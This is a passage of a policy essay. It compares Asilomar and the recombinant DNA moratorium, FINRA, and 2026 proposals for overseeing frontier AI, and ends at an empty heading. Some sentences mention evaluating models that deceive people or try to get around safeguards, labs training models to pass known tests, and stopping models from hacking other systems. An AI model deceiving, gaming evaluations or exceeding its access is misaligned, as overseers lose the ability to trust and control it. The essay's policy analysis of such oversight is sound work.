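On the evening before the vote, a panel of lawyers told the scientists about negligence suits and the government agencies that might take over if they failed to agree. Fredrickson, who became director of NIH that year, writes that this made them more determined to unite. The organizers spent the night drafting a statement, and Berg called for a vote as the lunch bell rang. Four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the original letter. Cohen protested that he couldn't support a text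 without seeing its wording.

NIH's new advisory committee met immediately after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded research. The full guidelines followed in June 1976 and were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to NIH's notice, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. They graded laboratories from P1, which required ordinary good practice, to P4, which required the airlocks and showers used for the most dangerous germs. They also graded bacteria from EK1, the standard laboratory strain, to EK3. At EK2, only one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. EK3 bacteria had to meet the same standard and pass tests in which researchers fed them to animals.

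Even with EK2, laboratories needed physical barriers. A litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria. If someone spilled it and one in 100 million survived, 10,000 would still be alive.

### Why the halt held

Molecular biology in 1974 was a small field whose leaders met several times a year. Most of its laboratories were in the United States, and NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects. The signers of the Berg letter included the inventors of the technique, so they were giving up their own lead.

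But personal acquaintance was probably not enough by itself. A few years earlier Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, was worried about some hybrid viruses he was studying and agreed to share them only with scientists who promised in writing to take precautions. Fredrickson reports that a number of researchers broke this promise. They belonged to much the same community that observed the moratorium, but they had made their commitment privately to one young scientist, whereas in 1974 the whole field knew what its members were supposed to have stopped doing.

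Scientists also gave up little under the moratorium. It covered a short list of experiments, and anyone tempted to break it knew a conference would reconsider it within months. Cook-Deegan compares this to racing drivers who hold their positions "for a few laps under the caution flag", and doubts that scientists would have accepted a permanent limit on the speed of their research.

A biologist who broke the moratorium would also have found it hard to benefit. Scientists are rewarded mainly with credit for discoveries, and to claim it they have to publish how they did the experiment, which would have revealed the violation. An editor could then have rejected the paper, and NIH could have refused the next grant. A company that secretly breaks a pause, by contrast, can take its rivals' customers.

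Nobody was close to selling a product, either. Berg and colleagues still wrote in 1975 that the technique had no practical application. There was some early commercial interest, and Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium. But companies lost little from a delay of a few months. Irving Johnson of the drug company Eli Lilly recalled in *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983) that the company had also halted work until after Asilomar. By contrast, the AI companies that have made statements about pacing already have products and paying customers.

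Biologists also had a selfish reason for caution. If an experiment created a dangerous microbe, the first person infected would probably be the one doing the experiment. Biologists therefore had more reason to be careful than a company whose accidents mainly harm outsiders.

The moratorium's perfect record needs some qualification, because no inspectors visited laboratories in 1974 and an unpublished violation might have gone unnoticed. But researchers in the field gossiped and competed for credit, so they would probably have heard about a major breach.

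### What Asilomar left out

On the third day of the conference, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of activist scientists. Its signatories, including the geneticist Jonathan Beckwith, did not believe molecular biologists could regulate the technology wisely on their own. They wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

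Critics have since argued that the organizers kept the public out by framing the problem as how to stop a bacterium from escaping. The organizers invited mostly biologists, who were the obvious people to answer that question but had no special authority on whether anyone should alter human genes, or who should decide.

Even on safety, the range of expertise was narrow, as most of the scientists invited were molecular biologists. When Anderson asked members of one working group to raise their hands if they had experience handling germs that cause epidemics, they sheepishly admitted that they had too little. A French participant, Philippe Kourilsky, thought the conference also lacked ecologists.

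Berg later defended the narrow agenda as deliberate. He argued that the participants had little time and that uses such as altering human genes were too speculative to settle in 1975. He also pointed to the reporters in the room as evidence that the scientists were not acting in secret. This defence is reasonable, given that the meeting had three and a half days to reach a decision. But the reporters could only describe the decision, and people who lived near the laboratories had no part in making it.

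The Office of Technology Assessment's *Regulation of Genetic Engineering*, a 1981 study for Congress, offers a more practical defence. It grants that involving the public from the start might have been better in principle, but argues that this would probably have slowed the process, and biologists were so eager to use the technique that they might have abandoned self-regulation. If so, leaving the public out helped the scientists agree quickly, but they had to deal with the public's objections later.

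#### Cambridge

In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held rancorous hearings about Harvard's plans for a containment laboratory and imposed a local moratorium. It asked a panel made up mostly of non-scientists to study the question. The panel decided that the research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions, and the council lifted its moratorium early in 1977.

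The dispute delayed some experiments for several months, but it undermined the fear that ordinary citizens would ban what they did not understand. Cambridge created a biohazards committee to visit laboratories and check their containment measures, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Several other local governments passed their own rules.

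#### Congress

Members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills between 1976 and 1979. Some would have licensed laboratories, and the strictest would have stopped all recombinant DNA research until someone had assessed the risk. In March 1977, people at a meeting in Washington assumed that some law would pass. Two major bills got through committee, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

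Cook-Deegan gives several reasons. Scientists were coming to agree that an accidental epidemic was unlikely, partly because they had found that different species exchange genes in nature. The first successes in cloning useful genes drew attention to the benefits. Biologists led by Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology, also lobbied hard against legislation.

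The bills failed but still had some effect. Fredrickson preferred guidelines because NIH could revise them quickly, and what Congress was proposing gave scientists who disliked his committee a reason to accept it. The threat of a law was thus a government backstop for the voluntary system, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was for INPO. In 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, had NIH add non-biologists to its advisory committee. Fredrickson had reservations but later decided that the new members helped to calm the politics.

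### The insulin race

In early 1977 a team at UCSF was competing with groups at Harvard and the City of Hope hospital to clone the rat gene for insulin, a step towards making human insulin in bacteria. The NIH guidelines allowed them to use only certified vectors (vectors are the plasmids or viruses that carry a gene into a bacterium). UCSF researchers had designed a better vector, pBR322, but NIH had not yet certified it.

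In mid-January the NIH advisory committee provisionally approved the vector pBR322 but wanted more data before the director certified it. Boyer phoned his laboratory with the news, and a colleague told Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months. Ullrich apparently took this as permission to use the vector and began work. Peter Seeburg, another young researcher at UCSF, used it to clone the gene for rat growth hormone.

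Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that NIH had not certified pBR322. On 2 March he confirmed that he had cloned the insulin gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned. He destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, after his department chairman talked to NIH's deputy director. The breach may therefore have begun as a misunderstanding, but he did not destroy the bacteria until more than six weeks after the meeting.

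Ullrich then repeated the work with another vector, which NIH certified on 18 April. UCSF announced the result at a press conference in May and did not mention the first attempt. Outsiders found out on 30 September, when the reporter Nicholas Wade described it in *Science*. The Senate held hearings, but UCSF and NIH took no further action.

In a later patent case, Eli Lilly argued that the researchers had knowingly used an uncertified vector. In his 1995 decision, the judge questioned how thoroughly the university and NIH had investigated, and ruled that the university's conduct made the patent unenforceable. An appeals court overturned the unenforceability ruling in 1997.

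Nobody was in danger, since tests completed in May 1977 showed that pBR322 was one of the safest vectors available. NIH certified it in July. The replacement Ullrich used was less safe, so the delay in certification had, if anything, made the research slightly riskier. The competing teams worked day and night, but NIH's committee met about four times a year.

But the breach shows how quickly the conditions of 1974 had disappeared. The rules now had no end date, and several rivals were close to obtaining a valuable gene. A scientist could also repeat a forbidden experiment legally and publish only the second version, so publication no longer guaranteed that a breach would be discovered. Cook-Deegan thinks the news might have led to a stricter law if it had broken in the spring, while Congress was considering its bills. Part of the political case for trusting scientists therefore depended on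 a clean record that they no longer had.

NIH's control over grants influenced scientists who rejected the reasons for the rules. Charles Thomas of Harvard, who had sat on the committee that wrote the guidelines, called the dangers imaginary. In late 1977 an environmental group found that NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments. NIH suspended his recombinant DNA grants for five months while it and Harvard investigated. They concluded that Thomas had misled Harvard's safety committee about his grants, but that his laboratory had always followed the guidelines.

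#### Companies outside the rules

Companies that took no NIH money could not lose a grant for ignoring the guidelines. Judith Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reports that most companies nevertheless decided to comply. In 1980 Congress considered a bill that would have required companies and privately funded institutions to at least tell the government about their genetic engineering, but did not act on it.

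The Office of Technology Assessment knew of no company that had broken the guidelines. It also warned that NIH had no power to enforce them on industry and, as a promoter of medical research, could not be expected to police companies aggressively. Until January 1981, NIH's committee had no expert on fermentation, the process of growing bacteria in large tanks, so its members might not have known what to look for even if a company had invited them to inspect its factory.

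Companies probably complied because doing so was cheap and became cheaper as NIH relaxed the guidelines. They also needed public acceptance and, later, government approval for their drugs, and they could have lost both in a safety scandal.

#### Relaxing the guidelines

NIH first eased the rules at the end of 1978. Experiments had produced no harmful effects, and a conference in 1977 had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a germ that could cause an epidemic. NIH lowered the required containment twice in 1980. In July 1981 it exempted most research with that strain, which about 80 per cent of studies used.

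That year David Baltimore, who had signed the Berg letter, and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code with no punishments. The advisory committee rejected the idea in February 1982, voting 17 to 3 to keep the rules mandatory for institutions that received NIH money. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder* notes that safety protocols agreed at Asilomar are still in force in the United States.

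In hindsight the fears were exaggerated, but nobody could have known that in 1974 without doing the kind of experiments that might have been dangerous. Some scientists took the later relaxation of the rules as proof that the moratorium had been an overreaction. The halt delayed a few lines of research by seven months. The rules that followed were a bigger burden, because laboratories had to build containment facilities that many turned out not to need. But NIH could loosen the rules as evidence arrived, which would have been harder if Congress had written them into law.

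The moratorium's success is also weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that scientists can stop for a while, but the feared disaster was so unlikely that a few secret violations would probably have done no harm. A moratorium on something truly dangerous might have to prevent every violation.

### Later pauses in biology

Biologists have tried to repeat the success of 1974 several times. In 2011, groups led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in flu research. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on such work. They extended it to about a year, and researchers appear to have complied.

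As in 1974, few laboratories could do the experiments safely, governments funded most of them, and the researchers had defined what they were stopping. But the pause did not settle whether the work was worth the risk. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for certain experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It resumed funding in December 2017, when it introduced a review process. This funding halt lasted three times as long as the first pause, and scientists could not end it themselves.

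Voluntary restraint worked less well for heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit. In December 2015 the organizers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to use the technique to create a child until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to its use. They set no date for a decision, and no funder or journal was in a position to stop a determined researcher from working with a fertility clinic. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV.

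He had a forerunner in Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles. In July 1980 Cline put recombinant DNA into two patients with a blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, while his university was still reviewing his proposal. The university rejected it the day after he finished treating the second patient. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. Cook-Deegan concludes from such cases that research moratoria usually work but that isolated individuals may violate them.

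One violation matters much more in fields where the result can't be reversed. Ullrich could destroy his bacteria, but no one could undo the changes He had made to the twins' genes. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019. Earlier that year Berg and 17 other scientists and ethicists had called for a global moratorium on using gene editing to create children, to last for a fixed period, after which each country would decide for itself what to do. No binding worldwide agreement followed, and by 2025 American start-ups were raising money to develop embryo editing.

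The call not to create mirror life came much earlier in a technology's development. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves, and a mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite versions. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognize such a bacterium and that natural predators might be unable to control it. It could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to create one, and funders not to pay for the attempt, unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe. Some of them had worked towards mirror cells, so they too were giving up their own plans.

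They thought that building a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. No laboratory yet knew how to build one by 2026, so the call had not really been tested. Scientists who agree that nobody should build the whole organism still disagree about which of the earlier steps to stop. A mirror-image ribosome, for example, could help chemists make long-lasting drugs, but it would also bring a mirror cell closer. The 1974 moratorium avoided this difficulty because the scientists who called for it could list the experiments they feared, and other biologists could work on other things for the seven months it lasted.

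## The case for a self-regulator under government supervision: FINRA and the 2026 AI proposals

Government played some background role in self-regulation by nuclear utilities, chemical companies and molecular biologists, but no law required anyone to join their schemes. Federal law does require American stockbrokers to belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that they pay for and help to govern. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it.

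FINRA exists to protect investors from dishonest or careless brokers, so its history is a poor guide to preventing catastrophes. But its members compete fiercely, like AI companies and unlike the utilities of 1979. In 2026 several AI companies and part of the Trump administration wanted to copy FINRA.

### How FINRA works

Every firm that trades securities for customers has to register with FINRA, and so do its individual brokers. A broker that leaves FINRA has to stop trading, whereas a chemical company could resign from Responsible Care and go on making chemicals. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, puts FINRA's membership at more than 3,000 firms and its budget at $1.3 billion, almost as much as the SEC's. Fees on the industry fund it.

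FINRA's rules cover how firms treat customers, supervise employees, keep records and guard against money laundering. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them, during which the public can comment. A full rewrite of a rule goes through public comment first and often takes a few months.

FINRA's staff examine firms and investigate suspected breaches. They can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or permanently ban it from the business. A firm can appeal a decision within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

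The SEC used to supervise the industry less closely. According to an August 2026 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the 1934 law left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hoped never to use it. But self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC control over more of the industry's rules and penalties.

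The courts have since also moved toward closer government oversight. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. Brokers' self-regulation has lasted about ninety years, but it has needed more and more government supervision.

### Complaints about FINRA's record

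*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. Whistleblowers say FINRA does little about problem brokers at major firms such as JPMorgan Chase. Brad Bennett, who once ran its enforcement department, thinks its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them periodically than to comply.

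Suppose that proper compliance would cost a firm $10 million a year, and that without it the firm pays a $15 million fine every three years. The fines average $5 million a year, so the firm saves $5 million a year by breaking the rules, and even a $15 million fine is too small to deter it.

FINRA was also slow to use one of its newer powers, which lets it label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors, and it labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting looked at public records of customer complaints, regulatory trouble and brokers who had come from expelled firms, and found at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that handle securities disputes, so it has some interest in finding misconduct. Still, FINRA's failure to label any brokerages is hard to defend if even a few of the 13 deserved it.

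Some conservatives object to FINRA for nearly the opposite reason: they think it is an unaccountable private body with too much power. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) notes that the newspaper had published a case for abolishing FINRA a year earlier. The article still favours a similar body for AI, because the technology moves faster than federal rule-making.

Thomas replies that FINRA and the bodies around it have learned from their scandals. In 1994 dealers on the Nasdaq exchange appeared to be keeping their margins wide by avoiding prices that ended in odd eighths of a dollar. The SEC then required more varied governing boards, with seats for the public. After Bernie Madoff's fraud, FINRA set up an office for whistleblowers. Thomas adds that the SEC has compared this model with the alternatives and consistently found its expertise, flexibility and lower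 cost worth the risk of industry influence. The SEC is not an entirely neutral judge, though, because it would have to do much of the work itself if it rejected the model.

He also thinks a body for AI would be easier to watch. Madoff could hide among thousands of brokerages, but an AI body would have perhaps a dozen members. A small membership would help against an obscure fraudster, but it would not address the whistleblowers' complaint that FINRA goes easy on the biggest firms, since nearly every member of an AI body would be a big firm.

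### Hassabis's proposal

In June 2026 the American government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful AI models, because it had no settled procedure for dealing with a dangerous one. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Axios that the crackdown was "a bit of a wake-up call".

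On 14 July he published an essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposing that the United States establish a standards body modelled on FINRA, overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by industry. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, and any model that scored above a threshold would count as frontier. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. The body would encourage frontier labs to publish technical details of their models, to vet key staff and to fund enough safety research.

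In the first phase, labs would voluntarily share models for review "up to 30 days before release". That wording seems to set a maximum, so a lab that handed over its model a week before launch could still claim to be taking part. In the second phase, all models, including foreign models and models that anyone can download, would have to pass the review before anyone could deploy them in the United States.

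Hassabis writes that the second phase could follow quickly once the tests have proved effective and robust, but he does not say who would decide whether they have. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who now directs research at the safety organization LawZero, saw the practical case for starting voluntarily. But Kahn reports that he told the plan's supporters they "absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules, and that he also wanted independent audits.

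The reviewers would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceived people or tried to get around its safeguards. At first they would consult the labs when writing the tests. Later they would develop secret tests, because a lab that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. They would replace outdated tests perhaps every three months.

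The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis told Axios that most members would be independent, including some winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. He wanted the body running by the end of 2026.

If the dangers became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the frontier labs. Hassabis mentions this in a single clause and does not explain who would call the slowdown, how long it could last or what would happen to a lab that refused. It would be the body's hardest task, because competitors gain far more by breaking an agreement to slow down than by skipping a test.

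Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who seldom agree, were among those who praised Hassabis's plan. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump who has generally opposed regulating technology, preferred it to direct government regulation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked for a stricter approach, with an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block unsafe models. Carmi Levy, an independent analyst, called the plan a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry determined to race ahead.

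### Thomas's answers on capture

Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate, had proposed a FINRA for AI in April. His *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) filled in many details at the end of July that Hassabis had left open. Much of his design is meant to prevent capture, in which the companies come to run the body for their own benefit.

Membership would be compulsory for any developer with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. Thomas admits that this threshold measures a model's scale and not what it can do, and he expects a better test to replace it. The government supervisor would control the threshold, because existing members would be tempted to set it to their own advantage.

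In April he had suggested a board seat for each company. By July he preferred to have the companies elect a smaller number of industry governors, so that no single firm could easily push through rules that favoured it. Independent governors would outnumber the industry governors by two or three. FINRA has a similar balance, with 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Each new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents.

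Thomas wants to protect the board from politicians as well, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Under Thomas's proposal, governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years and only the board could remove them, though the supervisor could veto new ones.

A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the self-regulator, and those companies would pass the cost on to their customers. INPO and the chemical association depended on dues from the companies they were supposed to discipline, but a developer could not threaten to withhold its share of a levy. The levy would also pay engineers about $1 million a year each, a salary Thomas does not expect Congress to let a government agency offer.

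He assumes that an industry body left alone would write one set of rules that satisfied the law and then stop. His proposal would therefore let the supervisor demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and impose its own if the body's response was inadequate. He would build this supervisor out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department that already tests frontier models.

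The body's examiners would audit how a company chose its data, trained its models and monitored them after release. They would also audit models that the company uses only internally. They could order extra testing or closer monitoring, while the supervisor would focus on large fines and on suspending models already in use. The supervisor could also act alone if the body did nothing. Thomas proposes that Congress exempt safety cooperation from antitrust law. Until it does, he proposes that the president sponsor a voluntary agreement that would be exempt under the Defense Production Act.

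Thomas expects the companies to favour enforcement because each rule burdens some of them more than others, so at least one will always gain when it is enforced against a rival. American chemical companies had a similar reason to be strict with one another, but their association expelled nobody. A dozen companies that all expect to be inspected may find it safer to be lenient with one another and hope for the same treatment. If so, his design depends mostly on a supervisor that is willing to step in.

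### Objections to copying FINRA

The Constitution limits how much power Congress can give to a private body. Morgan (2026) raises this objection for the Washington Legal Foundation in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*. The Cato Institute explains that the limit creates a dilemma, because a loosely supervised body may exercise public power without being accountable to the public, while close government supervision adds the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

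Cato's answer is to divide the work among several specialized private bodies. One might test for cybersecurity risks, supervised by the government's cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks, supervised by the health department. The bodies would write standards, run tests and recommend fixes. Either only a government agency could block a model, or the agency would have to promptly review a body's decision to block one before it took effect. Cato concedes that companies might look for the most lenient body. It is also unclear which agency would supervise tests for deception or loss of control, since no existing agency regulates either.

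In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, former and current specialists at the Council on Foreign Relations and Brookings, are more worried about money. They compare the plan with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They argue that a majority of independent directors may not be enough, because directors' interests can shift over time.

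They would not let any AI company's money influence how standards are written. Companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and research organizations with a record of public service would do the evaluations. Thomas's levy on computing power would probably not satisfy them, because AI companies buy much of that power and would still be paying for the rules.

Nguyen and colleagues also point out that evaluators currently see a model only if its developer agrees, under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. They want companies to commit funding and access together for several years, including access to unreleased systems. The body would need far better security than FINRA, because its tests might reveal how to carry out a serious attack and its early access to every lab's models would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

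There is no settled method yet for measuring how dangerous a frontier model is, so Nguyen and colleagues would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single test result. This makes sense for products that change every few weeks, but Responsible Care's auditors also certified processes in the chemical industry, and a company could earn its certificate while polluting more than its competitors.

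### How the supervisor dropped out

The White House never fully committed to a supervised body. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that let companies voluntarily share models with federal evaluators, but specified that nothing in it should be read as permitting compulsory licensing. According to a Hoover Institution paper, he had withdrawn a more ambitious draft because he did not want to hinder American leadership in AI.

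In July, however, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA and answerable to the SEC. The president's chief of staff was reviewing it. On 4 August officials met several companies to discuss how the government might review models before launch, but had no plan to publish the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). A draft executive order then failed to win enough support within the administration, Stan reports.

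OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decided to go ahead without it. They tentatively named their body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and their working group considered several well-known people for chief executive. As of late September, they had not said what powers it would have to enforce its rules. By early December, they do not appear to have published a charter, appointed a chief executive or announced any penalties.

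The three companies first wanted federal oversight, so it would be unfair to accuse them of inventing the body to escape supervision. But removing the supervisor changes the plan more than the borrowed FINRA model suggests. Without a law, no company has to join, any member can leave, and a company can refuse to pay a fine unless it has signed a contract to pay. There is also no agency that can write rules the members would prefer not to have.

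Companies outside the group would also lose a protection. When FINRA proposes a major rule, a small brokerage can object publicly, and the SEC has to decide whether to approve the rule. A supervisor for AI could at least hear complaints like that of Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere. In September he accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected that a few companies might draft them without the others and for their own benefit, The Straits Times reported.

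### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

Days after news of the Standards Authority emerged, Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signatories included Meta and Musk's xAI, which are not among the Standard Authority's three founders. xAI had been the only major lab outside the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing safety association.

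The signatories promised four layers of protection. Each company will have internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and will give the responsible staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. The company will also check that those controls work, have outside auditors assess them, and have an independent board committee review its progress reports.

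On paper this is stronger than the American version of Responsible Care in its first decade, when companies graded themselves without outside audits. The board committee also resembles INPO's last resort, taking a utility's failures to its directors. But INPO brought the directors its own inspectors' findings, so the company could not choose what they heard. Here the reports come from inside the company, so the board committee's oversight depends heavily on how freely the outside auditors can speak to the committee.

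The White House announced no means of enforcing the promises, which Trump called "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the agreement legal force, although Trump still opposed federal legislation on AI and Congress was deadlocked.

The table compares the arrangements on who is bound, who can see a breach and what a breach costs.

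| Arrangement | Who has to take part | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Every brokerage | FINRA's examiners, with the SEC above them | Fines, suspension or a permanent ban |
| Hassabis's proposal | Nobody at first; later, every frontier lab that wants to sell in the United States | The standards body, with government laboratories | In the later phase, no American release |
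| Thomas's design | Every developer above a threshold | The body's examiners, with a government supervisor | Extra testing, fines or suspension of a model |
| Standards Authority | Nobody | Outside auditors whom it certifies | Not announced |
| Joint Commitment | Nobody; six companies signed | Company staff, outside auditors and a board committee | None announced |

Companies continued to sign voluntary statements. On 4 December King Charles presented principles for AI that Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others had helped to develop. The principles call for humans to remain responsible for the most consequential decisions but are not intended to prescribe a regulatory system, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

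### The argument over the voluntary route

Trump defended the Joint Commitment, saying AI models were too complex for an outsider to examine easily. He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misused the technology. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said innovation and safety did not conflict and developers were "moving together as one". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the agreement a start.

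House Speaker Mike Johnson defended not legislating on the grounds that technological progress and the lack of consensus had made the House's own earlier report on AI obsolete, Duball reports. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute called a path towards a self-regulatory standard "in many ways a positive step", but warned that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

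Trump and Johnson each identify a real difficulty, but neither difficulty requires a voluntary scheme. Complex models are a reason to employ inspectors from the industry, as FINRA does, and those inspectors can still have legal powers. Rapid change is a reason for Congress not to write technical rules into a statute, but it could create a body that revises its own rules, as Thomas proposes. Huang's claim is harder to accept, since Anthropic had already dropped one of its own safety guarantees while complaining that competitors were "blazing ahead".

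At Brookings, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues the other side in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. His concern is how to make AI labs act in the public interest. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the danger, because the American people suffer the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions. Pascal's argument applies even if all six signatories fully comply with a scheme.

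Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* calls for a government licence for every frontier model. To get one, a developer would have to pass an audit by an approved independent firm, using standards from a neutral technical agency. The federal government was far from adopting this in 2026, but Illinois had already enacted a law requiring yearly outside audits for large AI models. That requirement would still apply to a company that lost interest in the Joint Commitment.

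## Does one AI company's accident cost the others?

The Standards Authority has no regulator to enforce its rules, so its founders would have to want to restrain one another. INPO's defenders say American utilities wanted this because an accident at one would hurt them all, but AI companies may not be in the same position. If a company would gain customers from a rival's accident, it has little reason to pay for inspectors who might prevent that accident.

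### What chemical companies lost from their rivals' accidents

Share prices are one way to measure whether an accident at one company hurts the others, because they reflect what investors expect a company to earn. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King followed 735 companies with chemical operations between 1980 and 2000. They searched newspapers for accidents at chemical plants and refineries, and kept 92 that had killed or injured someone. They left out Bhopal as too extreme.

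For each accident, they estimated how every other company's shares would normally have moved over the next five days, given the movement of the whole market, and compared this with the actual movement. If a share that usually matches the market falls by 0.1 per cent when the market rises by 1 per cent, its "abnormal return" is −1.1 per cent.

A company that had an average accident, with three or four injuries, lost about 1.4 per cent of its value. Before Bhopal, such an accident also cost other companies in the same branch of the industry about 0.3 per cent of their value. That loss rose to about 1.1 per cent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and was negligible afterwards. The pre-Bhopal figure is the least reliable, because only 4 per cent of the observations come from that period.

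Responsible Care therefore seems to have helped the industry, although its members cut pollution no faster than other companies. Barnett and King found that accidents at members' plants now did less damage to other companies. But when another company had an accident, members were no better protected than non-members. Barnett and King think that plant tours and quick explanations after accidents had reassured people, though they did not measure either. They also tested whether fading memories of Bhopal could explain the change, but adding the time since the disaster to their calculations made no significant difference.

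It is puzzling that companies joined, since a company outside the programme got the same protection without the paperwork. They may have wanted to maintain an institution that benefited everyone, as *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* concludes. Barnett and King's results also suggest that companies that lost more from other companies' accidents were the most inclined to join. Shared fate can evidently lead companies to join a scheme, but they want to suffer less from one another's accidents, and good public relations can achieve that without preventing any accidents.

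### When rivals lose less than the company at fault

In the five-firm example, skipping a safeguard saves a firm 10 a year but adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that costs every firm 300. Suppose instead that the accident costs the firm at fault 300 but each rival only 100. Skipping the safeguard then adds an expected loss of 3 for that firm and 1 for each of its four rivals, or 7 in all. Since the firm saves 10, the industry as a whole gains 3 each time a firm skips the safeguard.

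Free riding is then no longer the problem. If all five firms skip, each saves 10 and expects to lose 7, so none would want an inspectorate. But if each accident also costs bystanders 5,000, the firms together gain 15 a year while exposing the public to an expected loss of 250.

Rivals might even profit from an accident. If business worth 200 moves from the firm at fault to its four competitors in equal shares, and they suffer no other harm, each gains 50.

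| Effect of an accident on each rival | Industry's expected loss when one firm skips | Industry's result after saving 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Loses 300 | 15 | −5 |
| Loses 175 | 10 | 0 |
| Loses 100 | 7 | +3 |
| Gains 50 | 1 | +9 |

The break-even loss per rival falls as the number of firms grows, because each accident hurts more companies. With five firms, the industry gains from the safeguard only if an accident makes each rival lose more than 175. With twelve, the threshold is about 64.

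This makes Barnett and King's result less reassuring. If an industry body's publicity reduces each rival's loss from an accident from 300 to 100 but accidents remain just as likely, its members no longer have a financial reason to enforce the safeguard.

### The Hugging Face incident

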